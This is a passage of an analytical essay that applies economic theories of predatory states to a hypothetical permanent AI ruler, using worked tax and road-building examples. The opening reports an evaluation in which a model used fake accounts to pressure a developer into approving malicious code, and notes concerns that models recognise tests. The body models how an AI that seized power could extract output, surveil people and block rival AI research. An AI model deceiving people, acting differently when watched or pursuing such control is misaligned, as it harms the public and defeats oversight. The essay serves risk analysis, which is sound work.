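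Anthropic's risk assessments have become slightly less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations of its assessment, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger.

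A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is like a ruler that looks after the old because people are watching. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

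In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

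Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or to the values that training had produced. An AI capable of governing people permanently would not have such limited abilities, so people would have to rely much more on its values.

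## When a lasting interest makes extraction more efficient

Olson's theory predicts that an AI ruler will keep the peace, build roads and leave people a reason to work if it is patient, wants wealth and depends on what people produce. But such a ruler may raise output and still leave people very little to live on.

### A state that is worse than bandits

In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (2001) studied a primitive state whose rulers extort taxes for their own ends. They found that output and popular welfare can be lower under such a state than under organised banditry or anarchy. Like Olson's stationary bandit, these rulers may protect their subjects and so appear to govern in their interest.

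The made-up economy can show how a ruler might leave people worse off than thieves would. The autocrat's public goods give people a potential output of 50, but his 50 percent tax reduces national income to 25 and leaves them 12.5. Suppose that without him people would spend time guarding their own fields, which would limit potential output to 40, and that thieves would take a fifth of what they grew. If theft discourages work as much as taxes do, people would produce 32 and keep 25.6, more than twice what they keep under the ruler, even though his public goods raise their potential output.

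Moselle and Polak find that a ruler's ability to provide public goods can make people worse off once taxes have changed in response. This can't happen in McGuire and Olson's model, because people in it produce nothing without public goods. The tax rate in their model also doesn't depend on how much the ruler spends, so when the ruler builds a road, people keep the same share of a larger income and always gain.

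For example, a family might be able to grow 10 units of grain a year in a valley, or 6 in hills that tax collectors can't reach. The ruler can charge the family at most 4, because at any higher tax it would move. He then builds a road into the hills. The road makes hill farms more productive, but it also lets tax collectors reach them, so the family can no longer escape by moving. If the family needs 3 units to survive, the ruler can raise the tax to 7, leaving it with 3 instead of 6.

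Moselle and Polak add that such rulers choose public goods for the revenue they bring in. Such a ruler would build a road to a mine before building a park, even if the park would benefit people more.

Whether a ruler is worse than bandits depends largely on how thorough the bandits are. Olson's roving bandits take nearly everything they find, so almost any regular tax is an improvement. But thieves who miss most of the grain do less damage than a tax collector who knows where everyone lives. An AI ruler would probably be more thorough than both the thieves and the tax collector.

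Places without a state are usually poor, but Moselle and Polak argue that poverty may be the reason they have no state, since people who produce little may not be worth the trouble of ruling.

A longer reign doesn't necessarily help either. In an earlier version of the paper, Moselle and Polak (1997) let people form expectations about a long-lived king's taxes and still reached fairly pessimistic conclusions.

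Leeson and Williamson (2009), in *Anarchy and Development*, accept that a limited government with good courts, police and public services would be best for the world's poorest countries. But if nothing limits the government, they think people may be better off without its courts and police, because it will use them to prey on its citizens. They are writing about weak and failing states. An AI ruler would have far more capable courts and police, but it would be just as unconstrained.

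### When the ruler gets better at taxing

In the made-up economy, people produce a fraction 1 − t of what they could when the tax rate is t. Suppose the ruler finds ways to tax that discourage them less, so that they produce

1 − t^k,

where a higher k means less discouragement. At a 60 percent tax, people produce 40 percent of their potential output if k is 1, and 99 percent if k is 9. The formula is invented for illustration.

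Revenue is now proportional to t(1 − t^k), which is highest when (k + 1) · t^k = 1. At that rate people produce k/(k + 1) of their potential. Potential output is still 20√G. With these functions, the ruler always keeps as much as it spends on public goods.

| k | Tax rate | Spent on public goods | National income | Kept by subjects | Kept if the government acted for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
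| 1 | 50% | 6.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 42.2 |
| 4 | 67% | 28.6 | 85.6 | 28.4 | 91.5 |
| 9 | 77% | 48.6 | 125.4 | 28.3 | 99.6 |
| 19 | 85% | 65.8 | 154.2 | 22.5 | 100 |
| 99 | 95% | 89.3 | 187.1 | 8.5 | 100 |

Subjects gain at first, because the ruler can collect more and so has reason to spend more on making them productive. Their income peaks at about 29 when k is around 6. After that, higher taxes take away more than the extra public goods add. At k = 99, national income is more than seven times its original level, but subjects keep less than at the start. A government acting for everyone would use the same improvements to cut waste, and its people would never lose from them.

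In the last row, the ruler receives 95 percent of any rise in national income. By Olson's measure its interest is almost completely encompassing, so it funds public goods until the last unit raises national income by only 1.05. But its subjects are poorer than when its share was 50 percent. The ruler in the table gets its larger share by taxing more, whereas a ruling majority that gets a larger share by earning more in the market has a reason to tax less.

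The size of the early gain depends on the invented functions, but the eventual loss does not. Robinson (2001) points out in *When is a State Predatory?* that if taxes discouraged nobody, McGuire and Olson's ruler would supply public goods efficiently and set a tax rate of 100 percent. In practice, the ruler would have to leave people enough to live on and keep working.

Economists usually have good reason to want states to tax more efficiently. In *Institutions, Factor Prices and Taxation*, Acemoglu (2010) observes that many of the most harmful economic policies, such as barriers that keep new firms out of a market, are partly crude substitutes for taxes. A ruler who can't tax merchants directly might sell one of them a monopoly, which hurts everyone else. This suggests that better taxes would help, as they do in the upper rows of the table, but Acemoglu warns that this reasoning is incomplete.

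A ruler can also get better at extraction by getting better at seizing goods, but this may lower output. In Skaperdas's example of 100 people under one ruler, described earlier, when the ruler gets better at taking guarded goods, producers spend two thirds of their time guarding them instead of half. Total output falls from 40 to 30, and the ruler's profit rises only from 15 to about 15.2. Skaperdas notes that the ruler would still not want to commit to the lower tax.

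### Taxing people by what they could earn

Income taxes discourage work because anyone who earns more pays more. A ruler could avoid this by charging each person a fixed sum based on what they could earn, whether or not they earned it. Governments can't do this today because they can see people's incomes but not their abilities. The economist James Mirrlees built his 1971 theory of income taxation around this limit.

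Suppose a surgeon could earn 100 a year by working full time. Under a 50 percent income tax, she works part time, earns 60 and keeps 30. A ruler that knows her ability could instead demand 75 a year however much she earns. She can't pay that out of 60, so she works full time, earns 100 and keeps 25. The tax no longer discourages her from working more, because it doesn't rise with her earnings. The ruler gets 75 instead of 30, and she works longer hours for less money.

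An AI ruler might be able to set such a charge for every person. It could compare each person's school results, health, work and spending with those of millions of others, and test anyone it was still unsure about. People could try to hide their talents, as miners in Congo hid gold, but they would have to keep up the pretence at school, at work and at home. In the table, such a ruler would have a very high k.

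The AI's estimates of ability would have to be accurate, though. If it judged ability by what people produced, anyone who worked hard this year would owe more next year, so people would hold back, much as Soviet factory managers avoided beating their targets by a wide margin. If it overestimated someone's ability, it would demand more than they could pay. It would avoid these problems only to the extent that it could measure ability without relying on people's output.

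Better knowledge could also remove one way for people to get their taxes reduced. *No Taxation without Administration* explains why a monarch's subjects might resist a tax even when they expect to lose. Their willingness to take that risk is credible evidence that the tax is too high, so the Crown may lower it even after crushing the revolt. In this account, states grew because they became better at assessing wealth, and violent resistance declined as taxes rose. An AI that already knew how much tax each household could bear would learn little from a revolt, so people would gain little by risking one.

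### Rulers who keep their countries poor

The ruler described so far wants people to be productive. Many dictators seem not to have wanted this, even when they owned much of the economy. Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, eventually controlled about 85 percent of its economy and owned 60 percent of the land. Robinson reports that Trujillo nevertheless avoided building roads that would connect villages to the modern economy. Under Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire's road network shrank from 90,000 miles at independence to 6,000.

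Robinson thinks these rulers neglected roads because roads help opponents organise. In his model, public investment raises output but also the chance that another group takes power.

Suppose a road costs a ruler 10 and brings him 15 in revenue, a gain of 5. It also makes him 5 percentage points more likely to lose power next year, and losing power would cost him 20 a year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.7, that loss is equivalent to about 47 today, so the added risk costs him about 2.3 and he builds the road. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes him more patient, the loss is equivalent to 180, so the added risk costs him 9 and he does not build it. In this example, patience makes the ruler worse for his subjects, contrary to what Olson expected.

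A larger share of the economy can also make a ruler govern worse. He gains more from a road, but he also has more to lose if he falls from power. Robinson finds that Olson's argument clearly holds only when development doesn't threaten the ruler. Patience also makes roads more valuable to him if they last for many years, and theory alone can't settle whether this outweighs his stronger interest in keeping power.

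The historical cases fit this explanation but don't prove it. Robinson chose notorious dictators and did not compare them with a full list of rulers. Trujillo also seized much of the property he owned, which could have damaged the economy whether or not he feared roads.

Robinson also says that the Duvaliers in Haiti and the Somozas in Nicaragua were secure for many years. This looks like a problem for his theory, because a secure ruler in his model has no reason to hold back development. He could answer that they were secure partly because they had kept their opponents poor and scattered. Haiti had 500 miles of roads in 1959 and 370 ten years later.

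Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, call the fear behind such decisions the "political replacement effect". A ruling group may block innovation because it can erode the advantages that keep the group in office. They find that rulers are unlikely to block innovation when they face intense political competition or are highly entrenched. Rulers are more likely to block it between these extremes, when they are safe enough to survive without development but could lose power because of it.

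Russia and Austria may have been in this position in the early nineteenth century. Robinson cites historians who think both governments feared railways would spread revolution. By 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of track, while Britain had 9,797.

An AI ruler that could not be removed would have no political reason to keep people poor. It could build roads and universities without worrying that people would use them to organise against it. This supports Olson's argument, because many of the worst policies of human dictators may come from a fear of being overthrown that such an AI would not have.

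However, the AI would have to be almost perfectly secure. If its discount factor were 0.999, losing 20 a year would be equivalent to losing nearly 20,000 today. The AI would then refuse to build the same road if it added even a one in 3,000 chance of overthrow. A patient ruler that was very but not completely secure might therefore block a great deal.

A permanent AI ruler would probably block things selectively. Roads and clinics would hardly threaten it, but computer chips and research into rival AI systems might. It could let people grow rich in most ways while denying them the tools that would make them most productive. Its permanence might even depend on denying them those tools, just as the Duvaliers' security may have depended on bad roads.

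A ruler can also have economic reasons to hold people back. *Modeling Inefficient Institutions* distinguishes three possible sources of bad policy: trying to keep power, trying to raise revenue, and changing the price of labour or other inputs. Even a perfectly secure AI might close human workshops if they competed with its own mines for workers and pushed up wages. It would have less reason to do so if it could tax the workshops efficiently, since it could then take most of what they earned.

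### What the rancher's care is worth

A ruler that taxed efficiently and blocked nothing could preside over a very productive society, but high output would not by itself make people well off. In the table, subjects keep 12.5 when k is 1 and 22.5 when k is 19. They also produce half of what they could in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so they may be working far longer hours in the second. Like the surgeon, they could produce more and have less time to enjoy what they keep.

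They could also lose much of their freedom. If no other job would cover the surgeon's tax bill of 75, she can't become a teacher or look after her children, even though nobody orders her to operate. Under an income tax, she could take a lower-paid job and owe less.

Olson's comparison of an autocrat with a rancher has the same limits. A rancher who looks after his cattle also decides where they may go, which ones breed and when to slaughter them. If he can raise more beef by keeping them in pens, his interest in beef gives him a reason to do so.

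Thompson applies this reasoning to the extreme case of a superintelligence that enslaves people. He says that, in economic terms, a slave owner has a property right to someone's output and doesn't pay the market price for it. The AI would still want its workers to be productive. A patient AI would have reason to avoid torture if it reduced their output, and would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised the total it could extract over time. Thompson concludes that the AI's self-interest would give people "a shield against gratuitous cruelty".

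A lasting interest protects people only from cruelty that is unprofitable. Suppose the threat of beatings makes workers produce 10 more a year, while the injuries cost their owner 4. An owner who cared only about output would beat them, however long he expected to own them. Caribbean planters who could buy replacements went further and worked people to death.

Rewards may often work better than beatings. Threats are most effective when the work is simple and an owner can count the results, as with cutting sugar cane. They are less effective when work requires care, because a frightened or resentful worker can do it badly without anyone noticing. An AI might want people for skilled work that its machines couldn't yet do, which would give it a reason to treat them well. But it could also watch them closely enough to notice careless work, which would make threats effective in more jobs.

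The education an AI ruler provided would depend on what it needed. It might teach people to repair machines and leave out history and law. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, largely for fear of revolt. A secure AI would not share that fear, so it might allow any book that didn't reduce output. That would matter to the people who lived under it, but they would still have no right to refuse the work.

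Thompson's definition also makes slavery hard to distinguish from heavy taxation. In his model, taxation is a kind of theft, since people get nothing in return. The two differ mostly in things his payoffs leave out, such as whether people can choose their work, move house, marry whom they like or rest when they are tired. An AI would respect these choices only when doing so raised output or when it gave up little by doing so.

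### Power that is used gently

An AI ruler might find that contented, free people produce the most, and so tax them moderately and let them live much as they please. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people in such a position are still unfree. On his view, one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does.

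Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave can do as she likes only because he allows it. She has reason to watch his moods and flatter him, and she can't demand anything as a right. Pettit thinks freedom requires laws and institutions through which people can control those who have power over them.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue instead that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a kindly master will almost certainly never interfere, he takes away little of the slave's freedom, although the little he takes may still matter. A supporter of Olson could apply this view to an AI ruler. If the ruler would always lose by interfering in people's lives, its subjects could predict that it would leave them alone, and they might be freer than the citizens of a badly run democracy.

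But the prediction would be reliable only while the ruler's incentives stayed the same. Even if contented people produced the most at first, new machines or new ways of supervising workers could later make strict control more profitable. Their freedom would then shrink even on Carter and Kramer's view. On Pettit's view, they would not have been free before the change either, because they had no control over whether it happened.

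Someone who cares only about comfort may think this objection matters little, especially if the alternative is war or starvation, since Pettit's argument doesn't show that people would be worse fed or less happy under a gentle AI ruler. But higher output could not put right the wrong Pettit identifies, which would grow as the ruler became more secure, because a permanent ruler's subjects could never gain control over how it treated them.
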